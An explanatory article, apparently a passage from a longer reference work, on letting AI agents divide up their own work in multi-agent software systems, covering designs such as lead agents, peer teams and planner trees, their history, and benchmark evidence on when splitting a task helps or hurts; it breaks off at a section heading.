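# Letting AI agents divide up their own work: the case for and against self-directing multi-agent software systems

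## What it means for AI agents to divide up their own work

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, takes an action such as opening a file or running a program, and uses the result to choose the next action, until it judges the task done. Agents now write large pieces of software and carry out long research tasks, and many of these jobs are too big for one agent to finish in one pass. Someone has to decide how to split the job, which agent does each part and how to combine the results. Until recently, programmers mostly made these decisions in advance. Since about 2025 they have left more of them to the agents, and how many to leave is still an open question, partly of engineering and partly of oversight.

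*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent more formally, as a program in which a language model makes the main decisions about which actions to take towards a goal. The model makes these decisions by producing text. Ordinary software, called the scaffold or, by some engineers, the harness, reads that text and runs any command it contains. The scaffold also supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory, and may let it start other agents.

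A model's context is the text it can use at one moment. The context window is the maximum size of that text, measured in tokens, which are each about three quarters of an English word. Everything the agent reads goes into the context, including long files and error messages that turn out not to matter, so a long job fills the window. Quality tends to drop well before the window is full. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes an agent reworking the login code of three services. Perhaps 60% of the way through, it starts to mix details from an early step into a later one. The 60% figure is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, but this drop in quality is a common reason for splitting work up.

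A subagent is an agent that another agent starts in order to do one subtask. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its programming tool Claude Code, describes the usual procedure. The first agent writes a message describing the subtask. The subagent starts with a fresh context, so it has not seen the user's conversation or the files that the first agent read. When it finishes, it returns a summary, so most of what it read does not enter the first agent's context. An agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results is called a lead agent, or orchestrator.

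Agents in a team also need shared state, a record that all of them can read and change, such as a code repository or a task list. Each agent typically changes its own copy of the code first, and a merge then combines those changes into the common version. Verification means checking the result with tests, a proof checker, another agent or a person. Decomposition is the division of the task into parts, including their order and the dependencies between them.

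### An example: moving a shop's payments

Suppose a web shop wants to move its payment code from one payment company to another. A sensible first decomposition has five subtasks:

1. charge customers at checkout through the new provider;
2. handle refunds through the new provider;
3. move customers' saved cards across;
4. adapt the monthly accounts report;
5. delete the old provider's code.

The first four look independent, so four agents can work on them at once. The fifth has to wait.

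Halfway through, the agent working on refunds reads in the new provider's documentation that the provider will refund only payments it took itself. The shop accepts returns for 60 days, so for two months after the switch some refunds must still go through the old provider, and the five-part division is now wrong. Checkout has to record which company took the money for each order. The refund code needs two routes, and the accounts report has to combine figures from two companies. Some of the old code must stay for now. The agents also need a sixth subtask, adding a field to the order database, which should have come before several of the others. The checkout agent may already have finished without it.

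Nobody was careless here, because no one had a reason to read the documentation containing the rule closely until work on refunds began. In large projects, such details often emerge only once work is under way. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agent runs lasting weeks at the software company Cursor. Lin reports starting from the view that nobody can tell at the outset how a large project should be divided.

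What happens next depends on who can change how the work is divided. If people fixed the five subtasks, the refund agent can do its part as written, or stop and report. If a lead agent chose them, that agent can change the plan, provided the refund agent mentions the rule and the lead agent works out which other subtasks the rule affects. If the agents are equals, the refund agent can add the sixth subtask to the list itself, but the checkout agent still has to find out about it.

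### Who chooses, and how many do the work

Discussions of "multi-agent systems" often run two questions together. One is who chooses the subtasks. The other is how many agents carry them out.

Having multiple agents is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to divide up its own work. A single agent does this when it writes itself a to-do list for a payment job and rewrites the list after finding a refund rule. But if a programmer sets a designer agent, a coding agent and a testing agent to always work in that order, none of them has any say in how the work is divided.

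| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| **People choose the subtasks** | The agent works down a checklist that a programmer wrote | Agents with fixed roles work in an order that people set |
| **Agents choose the subtasks** | The agent writes its own to-do list and revises it | A lead agent splits the job and hands out the parts, or equal agents do this among themselves |

The top row holds fixed workflows, in which people define the sequence of steps or set of roles before the task starts. The bottom row holds self-directed decomposition, in which the agents choose how to divide the work while they do it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for developers, makes nearly the same distinction between "workflows", which follow predefined code paths, and "agents", which direct their own process.

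Two designs in that guide show that counting agents is a poor way to tell who divides the work. In parallelisation, a program sends separate parts of a job to several models at once and gathers the results. In orchestrator-workers, a central model sends out the parts and gathers the results. The two designs look almost identical on a diagram, but a programmer defines the parts in the first, while the central model chooses them in the second after reading the request. Anthropic recommends orchestrator-workers for tasks whose parts nobody can predict, such as a code change where the number of files involved depends on the change.

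If five agents under a lead finish the payment job sooner than one agent does, the gain may come only from having five agents work at once. A programmer's five-part plan might then have been just as fast. To learn whether agents should choose the subtasks, an experimenter has to keep the number of agents fixed and vary only who draws up the plan.

Within one product, people can also control the number of agents while Claude decides how to divide the work. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, Claude picks the size of a team by default, but a user can ask for exactly four agents and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a command that makes Claude split one large change among subagents, within a range of 5 to 30 set by people.

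An agent can choose a division once, at the start, and then keep to it. Claude Code has a feature roughly like this, in which Claude writes a script that runs many subagents, and the work then follows the script's plan instead of the model's turn-by-turn judgement. This isn't a fixed workflow in the sense above, because an agent chose the subtasks. But if the script doesn't allow for surprises, the refund rule will disrupt it just as it would disrupt a programmer's plan. The cases that matter most for the argument are those in which agents can still revise the division after the work has begun.

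### Five arrangements in use

Real systems range from full human control over how the work is divided to almost none. The cut-offs along this range are somewhat arbitrary, and many products mix several arrangements.

In the most controlled systems, people define every step. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, survey systems that repair reported faults in existing code. One of these, by Xia and colleagues, always runs the same three steps: find the faulty code, write a repair, and check the repair. A language model does the work inside each step but never adds a fourth. This process is efficient and easy to reproduce. Li and colleagues note that agents free to make every decision often take redundant actions, which makes them expensive to run.

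Other designers fix the roles but give agents more freedom within them. The same survey describes MAGIS, a system of four agents that hold meetings with one another and whose roles copy those of a human software team. In strict versions of fixed roles, people also decide what each role does and when, so no agent chooses a subtask. In looser versions, one agent acts as manager and may still divide up the particular job it is given.

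A lead agent chooses the subtasks as it works. Claude Code's ordinary subagents are an example. People can write short descriptions of the kinds of subagent available, restrict the tools each may use, or forbid delegation altogether, but they don't list the subtasks. Claude compares the request with the descriptions and delegates part of it when one seems to fit. In the research feature that Anthropic built on Claude, a lead agent similarly assigns searches to subagents that run in parallel.

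It is also possible to do without a lead. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. He told each agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and figure out what to do next. The agents claimed tasks through the shared repository:

1. An agent writes a small text file named after the task into a common folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control program Git forces the second to pick another.
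2. The agent works on its own copy of the code, merges in the others' changes, sends its own changes back and deletes the file.
3. The scaffold starts a new session with a fresh context, and the cycle begins again.

In most cases, an agent took up the next most obvious problem. Carlini still gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or improving the documentation, and he put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback that showed agents whether they were making progress.

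Anthropic's agent teams fall between the last two arrangements. A lead agent creates a shared list of tasks, but its teammates can message one another directly and claim the next free task when they finish one, without waiting for the lead. A task can depend on others, and no agent can claim it until those are complete. In the payment example, this would keep agents from deleting the old code until the refund work was complete, provided the lead had recorded that dependency. It would not prevent problems from a dependency that no agent had discovered. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default.

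In the last arrangement, subagents start further subagents. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor built a web browser this way. A root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. When a planner judges that its share of the work can be subdivided, it starts subplanners, each of which owns one slice and may divide it again. Workers complete the resulting tasks on their own copies of the code and send a written report to the planner that requested the work. For the payment job, a root planner might give all the refund work to one subplanner, which could then add the second refund route without changing the top-level plan. The new database field would be harder because it crosses the boundary between slices.

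People usually set how deep such a tree can grow. Claude Code lets subagents start subagents down to three layers below the main conversation, and by default it won't start another while 20 are running. In its agent teams, a teammate cannot start teammates of its own. Osmani thinks this limit is deliberate and meant to guard against runaway costs and loss of human oversight.

These arrangements are alternatives, and a project need not go through them in order. On the browser, Lin went from a single agent with a plan to a team of equals, then to fixed roles with all the planning done first, then to one agent that both planned and supervised, and then to the tree of planners. The version that planned everything first was too rigid, which is the same problem as in the refund example. When agents ran into new issues, some went on in unhelpful directions until the next round of planning.

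### Early history

Researchers were working on this well before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed that computers in a network share out work by negotiation. A computer with a task to hand over announced it to the others, those able to do it sent bids, and the first computer awarded the contract to the best bidder. The winner could split the task and announce the pieces in the same way, so a machine could be a contractor for one task and a manager for another. Smith demonstrated the protocol on a problem in distributed sensing, where the data come from sensors in different places. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) presented the contract net as a general framework for cooperation among loosely connected problem solvers with no central controller.

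Today's task lists work similarly but without bidding, since the first agent to claim a task gets it. The larger difference is that programmers in Smith's day had to write the rules for dividing a task. A language model can propose how to divide a task that no programmer foresaw, though its division may not be a good one.

The first widely known experiments with language models came in 2023 and fell in opposite corners of the table above. AutoGPT and BabyAGI were open-source programs that ran a model in a loop on whatever goal the user typed in. BabyAGI kept a task list. One request to the model carried out the first task, another added new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. The model chose the subtasks, and there was no real team. Both programs tended to drift from the goal or repeat themselves. MetaGPT and ChatDev, research systems from the same year, imitated software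 companies. They had several agents in roles such as architect, programmer and tester, and people had written both the roles and the order in which the agents acted.

The products of 2025 combined the two ideas by running several agents under a lead agent that chose what each should do. In January 2026 Cursor's browser project drew wider attention. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments with swarms of agents were by then a couple of years old but that, in Cursor's view, newer models could stay coherent for much longer. At about the same time, the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K2.5 and, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), promised a "self-directed agent swarm paradigm". Anthropic launched its agent teams in February. According to Osmani, developers had already found the unreleased feature inside Claude Code and had been building their own workarounds.

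By July 2026, Cursor had a newer design with only planners and workers. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes using it to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The tree of planners grew to fit the task instead of being set in advance, though people still supplied the two roles and the manual.

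## Reasons for letting agents choose the subtasks

Engineers give four main reasons for letting agents divide up their own work. First, nobody can list the subtasks of a large job before it begins. Second, people divide work in ways that suit people and may not suit language models. Third, a division that helps this year's model may hinder next year's. Fourth, once many agents run at the same time, the people who plan for them and check their results can't keep up. A reader can accept one of these reasons and reject the rest, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

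### Nobody can list the subtasks in advance

The refund rule in the payment example is a small case of this. Research is a stronger one, since whatever a researcher finds changes what is worth looking up next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, gives this as the reason why the company did not program a fixed series of searches into Claude's research feature. The feature works in five steps:

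1. The lead agent reads the user's question, judges how hard it is and drafts a plan. It saves the plan outside its context, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise disappear.
2. The lead agent starts several subagents, typically three to five at once, and writes a brief for each. A good brief states the objective, the form the answer should take, the tools and sources to use, and where the subtask ends.
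3. Each subagent searches on its own. After each result it looks for gaps and chooses its next search.
4. The subagents return their findings and the lead agent combines them. If something is missing, it changes its plan or starts more subagents.
5. When the lead agent judges that it has enough, a separate agent goes through the report and matches its claims to sources.

The division of work can therefore change between rounds of searching but not within one, because in the 2025 version the lead agent waited for the whole batch of subagents to finish and could not redirect any of them in the meantime.

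Early versions divided the work badly. The lead agent's instructions to subagents were sometimes too short. When it told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The lead agent also misjudged how much effort a question needed, and sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple one. Anthropic's engineers still let it choose the subtasks, but they added rules to its instructions about how much effort to use. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research may use more than ten subagents.

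Anthropic's own example of success shows the value of working in parallel, but has little to do with unpredictable subtasks. A team of agents was asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. It split up the job and found the answers, while a single agent searching one item after another failed. A programmer could have split this job just as well, with one subtask per company.

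The argument from unpredictability shows only that someone must be able to change the subtasks after work has begun, and that could be a person. A programmer who was watching could have rewritten the five payment subtasks within minutes of the refund rule turning up. The case for leaving this to agents depends on people being too slow or too busy to do it.

Many jobs also have steps that people know in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 systems in everyday use and found that 16 followed a sequence set by practitioners. Often the agent was taking over part of an existing business process. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% for fewer than five. The people interviewed said this was mainly for reliability and control. These findings are evidence of what companies were willing to trust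 in 2025, which may differ from what would have worked best.

### Dividing well or spending more

Anthropic compared a single agent running Claude Opus 4 with a team in which Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On an internal test of research questions, the team did 90.2% better. This is presumably a relative gain, so if the single agent scored 40, the team scored about 76. Anthropic did not report the actual scores.

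The team's results may owe more to the number of tokens it used than to the lead agent's choice of subtasks. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so going from one agent to a team nearly quadruples the use. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp, a test in which agents browse the web for facts that are hard to find. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem.

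If that is right, a lead agent could divide a question carelessly, with overlaps and gaps, and its team might still beat a single agent because the team had read four times as much. But the 80% is only a correlation, and the choice of model also matters. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

The benefit of dividing the work is also hard to separate from the benefit of processing more text. A single agent can't simply read four times as much, because its context window fills up, whereas each subagent has its own window. Willison (2025), a programmer who had previously been sceptical of such designs, considered this the key benefit in *Anthropic*, a blog note on the research system. But subagents would also have their own windows if a programmer had written their subtasks, and Anthropic reported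 no comparison with such a team, though researchers have since run controlled tests of one agent against several.

A later result fits the spending explanation fairly well. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its BrowseComp results by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The 90.2% came from a different test, so the two figures can't be compared directly. But by then single agents could also get past the limit of their window through compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier context and carries on from the summary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp however large a budget it had for compaction, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% with the same set-up and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. At least for searching, splitting the work adds less once a single agent can make good use of a large budget.

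Anthropic was more cautious about software in 2025, writing that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. The same month, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, objected to multi-agent designs altogether, arguing that agents that can't see each other's work make conflicting decisions.

### People's divisions may not suit models

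Software companies separate designers, programmers and testers partly because each skill takes a person years to learn. A language model has no such reason to specialise. In a system like MetaGPT or ChatDev, the "tester" and the "programmer" may well be the same model with different instructions. A model is limited by its context, so a good division of work might be one that keeps irrelevant text out of each agent's context window, even if the resulting roles don't match human jobs.

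Lin reports some support for this from Cursor's long runs. His team borrowed ideas from the design of human organisations and found that not all worked for agents. For example, they added an integrator, an agent responsible for quality control and resolving conflicts between other agents' changes. The team dropped it because the workers could already handle conflicts themselves, and it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

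*BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real problem reports in public software projects. An agent receives a report and the code as it stood at the time, and succeeds if its change passes the project's tests. The researchers wanted a lead agent with a few specialised subagents, for jobs such as finding the faulty code, without having to design the subagents by hand.

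Their method treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must decide how often to return to a good one and how often to try another. Here each candidate subagent is a machine. The search goes like this:

1. Claude writes a first set of candidate subagents, each with instructions and a description of what it needs and returns.
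2. In each round the program picks three candidates, and a model writes instructions for a lead agent to use them. The team then tries a set of 12 practice problems.
3. A language model reads the record of each attempt and marks every subagent as helpful or not. Xu and colleagues did this because a useless subagent can look good simply by sharing a team with strong ones.
4. The program updates the scores and picks the next three. From time to time it also adds a newly written candidate, with probability θ / (θ + N), where N is the number of candidates so far and θ is a constant. New candidates thus become rarer as the collection grows.

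To pick a team, the program ranks each candidate by

average helpfulness + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the program has tried that candidate. The square root is a bonus for candidates with little testing behind them. In round 10, a subagent with an average of 0.8 over eight trials scores about 1.56. One with an average of only 0.5 over two trials scores about 2.02, so the program tries it first. After 20 rounds, or roughly 12 hours of computing, Xu and colleagues kept the two most helpful subagents.

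They compared the result with three alternatives, all running the same fairly small open model, Seed-OSS-36B. SWE-bench Verified has 500 human-checked problems. The version of SWE-bench Live used here has 300 newer problems, which are less likely to be in a model's training data.

| Arrangement | Solved on Verified | Solved on Live |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 49.8% | 12.3% |
| Lead agent with hand-made subagents | 47.4% | 14.0% |
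| Lead agent with subagents from an evolutionary search | 46.0% | 17.0% |
| Lead agent with subagents from BOAD | 53.2% | 20.0% |

The hand-made subagents, which came from earlier research systems, did worse than a single agent on Verified and slightly better on Live. BOAD beat them on both. Its team used about as many tokens as the single agent on Verified and 24% fewer on Live, so extra token use doesn't explain its results, which makes them easier to interpret than Anthropic's.

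There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. When Xu and colleagues used a similar search to improve only the single agent's instructions, with no subagents, it reached 16.3% on Live. So about half of the gain over the plain single agent may come from better instructions rather than a better division. The score also depended heavily on the number of subagents. Two gave 20.0%, one or three gave 16.3%, and five gave 13.7%. Since these tests used the same 300 problems as the main result, the 20.0% is the best of several attempts and probably overstates the method's performance a little. Automating the search also doesn't guarantee a good result, since the evolutionary search was just as automatic and came last on Verified.

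BOAD also isn't self-directed decomposition as defined earlier, because a search fixed the specialised roles before the work began and the lead agent then decided when to call on them. The experiment is decent evidence that people are poor at guessing which divisions suit a model, but it doesn't show that a model can choose a good one in the middle of a job.

When the researchers gave the same two subagents to a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score on Live rose from 13.7% to 16.3%, a smaller gain than the original model's. A division of work that suits one model may suit another less well.

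### Fixed scaffolds age

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a well-known source in AI research for the idea that built-in human knowledge goes out of date. Sutton looked back over 70 years of work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, he saw that building researchers' own understanding of the problem into a program helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Eventually a more general method did better by applying much more computation to search or learning. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

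Sutton was writing about research methods, before language-model agents existed. Engineers who apply his lesson to scaffolds treat a fixed division of work as built-in human knowledge. The comparison is reasonable but loose, because handing the plan to a model adds no search or learning by itself, though the model's ability to plan did come from learning. BOAD, which searches for its division of work, is in some respects closer to what Sutton recommends. He also grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, and a company that expects to replace its scaffold within a year may care mainly about the short term.

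For a while, the evidence on software seemed to count against letting agents choose their subtasks. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether repairing code needed autonomous agents at all. In their three-step system, mentioned above, the model narrows the search for the faulty code from files to functions to lines, then writes 40 candidate repairs. The program discards those that fail the most tests and takes the most common repair among the rest.

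On the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, Agentless solved 32% at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own actions, solved 18% at $2.53 using the same model, GPT-4o. No other open-source system scored higher than Agentless, though a few were cheaper. Several closed commercial products did score higher, up to 43%. Xia and colleagues argued that agents left to choose their own actions get lost because they have too many options, and that they are bad at discarding misleading information, so one early mistake can spoil everything after it. An agent might also take 30 or 40 turns on a problem, which makes it hard for a person to find where it went wrong.

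Most of these objections concern the models of the time, and the models changed quickly. By Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a fixed pipeline made little difference to scores on SWE-bench Verified. Xu and colleagues report that with GPT-4o, Agentless, which uses a fixed pipeline, solved 38.8% of the problems, while SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, solved 23.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless solved 50.8%, and OpenHands, which also chooses its own steps, solved 53.0%. In late 2024 Anthropic got 49% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only a command line and a file editor.

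Scaffolds have since become simpler still. The SWE-agent team later wrote *mini-swe-agent*, whose central part is about 100 lines of code. It runs one agent in a single loop, gives it only the command line as a tool, and appends each action and its result to a record. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, it solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified. Its developers now consider much of the special tooling they built in 2024 unnecessary. The SWE-bench maintainers use *mini-swe-agent* to compare models fairly, because it has no special structure that might favour one of them.

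This history supports letting a model choose its own steps, but it doesn't support using teams of agents, since the design that caught up with the pipeline was a single agent. The newer scores show that a capable model can manage repairs of this size without a pipeline. The 74% doesn't prove that a pipeline is harmful, because Agentless might also do well with Gemini 3 Pro.

The evidence from longer projects is more mixed. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a scaffold for building whole applications with three agents: a planner that expanded a short request into a specification, a builder, and an evaluator that tried out the result. The scaffold also made the builder work in "sprints" of one feature each. With Claude Opus 4.5, the scaffold produced a playable game maker, while a single agent's version did not work, but the scaffold cost more than 20 times as much. When Opus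 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints, and the builder still worked coherently for over two hours.

The engineer kept the other two roles, the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the builder started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator still caught important gaps, such as a record button in a music program that recorded nothing, though on easier tasks it had become a waste of money. An earlier attempt to remove most of the scaffold at once had also failed to match the original's results. These are one engineer's judgements on a few applications, but they suggest that small fixed steps become unnecessary sooner than the separation between planning, building and checking. The engineer expects better models to make new scaffolds possible for harder tasks, rather than to make scaffolds unnecessary.

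### People become the bottleneck

Even a person who divides work better than a model can divide only a limited amount of it. Engineers at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five sessions of the coding agent Codex at a time. With more, they forgot which session was doing what and became less productive. A person with that limit could not write and update subtasks for the hundreds of agents in Cursor's browser project.

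OpenAI responded with Symphony, a system that has agents take work from a team's issue tracker, its list of open jobs. The company reports that on some teams the number of changes accepted into the code rose by 500%. It is unclear how much of this increase depends on who chooses the subtasks. People usually write many of the entries in an issue tracker, so much of the gain may come from people no longer having to start and steer every session by hand. The number of changes is also a poor measure of progress. In Cursor's SQLite work, Lin compared two versions of the agent team running the same model. The older version made changes at about 70 times the rate of the newer one, but he judged most of its changes to be busywork.

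*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand. He estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. At first the engineers broke large goals into smaller pieces themselves and asked Codex to build each one. By the end, an agent could take a new feature from a single request to the merge, and some runs lasted more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

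As the amount of code grew, people's capacity to check it became the bottleneck. Letting agents choose the subtasks saves planning time but doesn't reduce checking, and may even increase it, because reviewers have to understand a division of work that the agents chose. Lopopolo's team got round this by handing most of the reviewing to agents too. Agents review each other's changes, and people may look at them but don't have to. Handing over review is a separate decision from letting agents choose the subtasks, and it has its own risks.

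The team limited the agents' freedom by imposing a rigid structure on the code, with fixed layers and strict rules about which layers may depend on which. Automatic checks enforce this structure. Before they had written enough of these rules, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code. Lopopolo describes the approach as central control of boundaries with freedom inside them. He warns that the results depend on heavy investment in this particular code base and may not carry over elsewhere.

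However freely agents divide the work, a person still has to say what the software should do. Lin expects good descriptions of intent to become the scarce resource in software engineering. His agents had the SQLite manual to work from, and few projects start with anything like it.

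## When dividing a task helps and when it hurts

An agent that can divide its own work first has to decide whether to divide it at all. Splitting a task lets several agents work at once, each with a fresh context, but it also creates work that a single agent doesn't have, such as writing briefs, waiting for results and combining them.

### A simple model of the time saved

Suppose the payment job from the first section would take one agent 100 minutes. Of these, 40 are serial work that agents can't share out, such as deciding how to record orders and running the final tests. The other 60 go on checkout, refunds, saved cards and the accounts report, which several agents can handle at the same time. Each agent also costs the lead agent 3 minutes, for briefing it and merging its changes. With n agents, the job takes

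T(n) = s + d/n + cn

minutes, where s is the serial work, d the divisible work and c the briefing and merging cost per agent.

| Agents | Serial work | Divided work | Briefing and merging | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, undivided | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 6 | 76 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 12 | 67 |
| 5 | 40 | 12 | 15 | 67 |
| 12 | 40 | 5 | 36 | 81 |
| 20 | 40 | 3 | 60 | 103 |

Without the last term, this is a version of Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. Adding agents would always shorten the job a little, but never to less than 40 minutes. Because of the last term, extra agents eventually slow the job down, and 20 agents take longer than one.

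The best team size is the point at which another agent adds as much briefing and merging time as it saves in work. Setting the derivative, −d/n² + c, to zero gives n = √(d/c), which here is about 4.5. Because of the square root, a job with four times as much divisible work needs only twice as many agents. If c is more than a quarter of d, no team saves any time. In the payment job, that limit is 15 minutes per agent, because two agents would then save 30 minutes of work but add 30 minutes of briefing and merging.

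The model makes three assumptions that may not hold. It assumes equal parts, but if refunds take 25 of the 60 minutes, four agents need 77 minutes, not 67. It assumes that agents deal only with the lead. If every agent has to consult every other, four agents make 6 pairs and twelve make 66, so coordination time grows much faster than cn. It also assumes that someone knows s and d beforehand, but the refund rule turned seemingly divisible work into serial work halfway through.

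The model also covers only time. It doesn't predict cost or the quality of the result, which splitting a task can raise or lower. In the model, five agents do 115 minutes of work in total, only 15% more than one agent. Real teams often use several times as many tokens as a single agent, partly because each subagent has to read much of the same material and then check its own part.

### Teams are often slower

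Agents that divide up coding tasks usually take longer than agents working alone. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code on 354 tasks, once with subagents enabled and once without. When subagents were enabled, the lead agent decided whether, when and how to use them. Enabling them increased the average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that an agent solved both ways, 28% were faster with subagents enabled, and 13% were at least a fifth faster.

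Dividing a task into separable parts can still fail if the lead agent leaves no time to merge them. In one example, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences. The lead agent spent the first 17.5 minutes studying the original and writing the code that all the parts would share. It then divided the work on 22 commands among 20 subagents, started them all at once, and waited for the whole batch, assuming they had up to two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out, so the lead never joined or tested the parts, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

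The time saved by dividing a task depends partly on how much of the result has to fit together. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had Codex build whole programs, either as a single agent or as a team in which the main agent could start up to 20 subagents. On NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents write a software library from a description, teams finished in 19 minutes on average and single agents in 27. On ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild an existing program that they can run without seeing its code, both took about 40 minutes. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so teams were ahead after five minutes. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, and none can pass until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The teams' main agents typically wrote that file later than single agents did.

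Adding agents to a fixed workflow can also use up the available time. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested workflows of one, three, five and seven agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The agents mostly worked one after another, so each new role added time without taking on much of the existing work. With GPT-5-mini, success rose from 29.6% for one agent to 34.1% for three and 34.8% for five, then fell to 31.5% for seven. About 3 tasks per run ran out of time with one agent, compared with 50 with seven. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, success stayed near 10% regardless of the number of agents.

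For small jobs, the overhead of dividing the work can be larger than the job itself. Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, compared multi-agent workflows with a single prompt on five software jobs, using small open models. The workflows took about six times as much time and energy. The single prompt had the best average accuracy on every job except finding security flaws, where the workflows did best.

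### Which tasks suit a team

The broadest test of how the task matters comes from researchers at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers the system puts together without comparing them;
- a centralised team, with a lead agent that hands out the work and checks the results;
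- a decentralised team, in which equals debate until they agree;
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some direct messages between the other agents.

The current version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one arrangement and one of six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions. The researchers also gave each arrangement the same maximum number of iterations, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone. They report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for all five arrangements.

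The table gives each team's percentage change relative to the single agent, so the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis appears as a gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
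| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but that figure is little help in predicting how a team will do on a particular task. In the financial work, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. In the Minecraft tasks, agents make objects, and each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. Almost none of this work could be divided (d in the time model was close to zero), and the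 agents' messages used up a limited budget.

#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents help less as the single agent gets better, and that they start to do harm once it succeeds about 45% of the time. They derived this threshold from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In the relevant part of it, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

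where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of roughly 45%.

A team plausibly has less to gain when one agent already does well, but the 45% threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be quite far from 45%. Results from the same benchmark also tend to be similar, and after accounting for this, the researchers treat the −0.236 as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect. Six benchmarks are too few to separate the effect of a high starting score from that of other task features. The Minecraft tasks, for example, have both a high starting score and a strict order of steps. Still, the threshold gave the right answer for 94% of the model-benchmark pairs on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Newer models working alone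 solve well over 45% of SWE-bench Verified, so if the rule holds even roughly, repairs of that size no longer call for a team.

#### Error amplification

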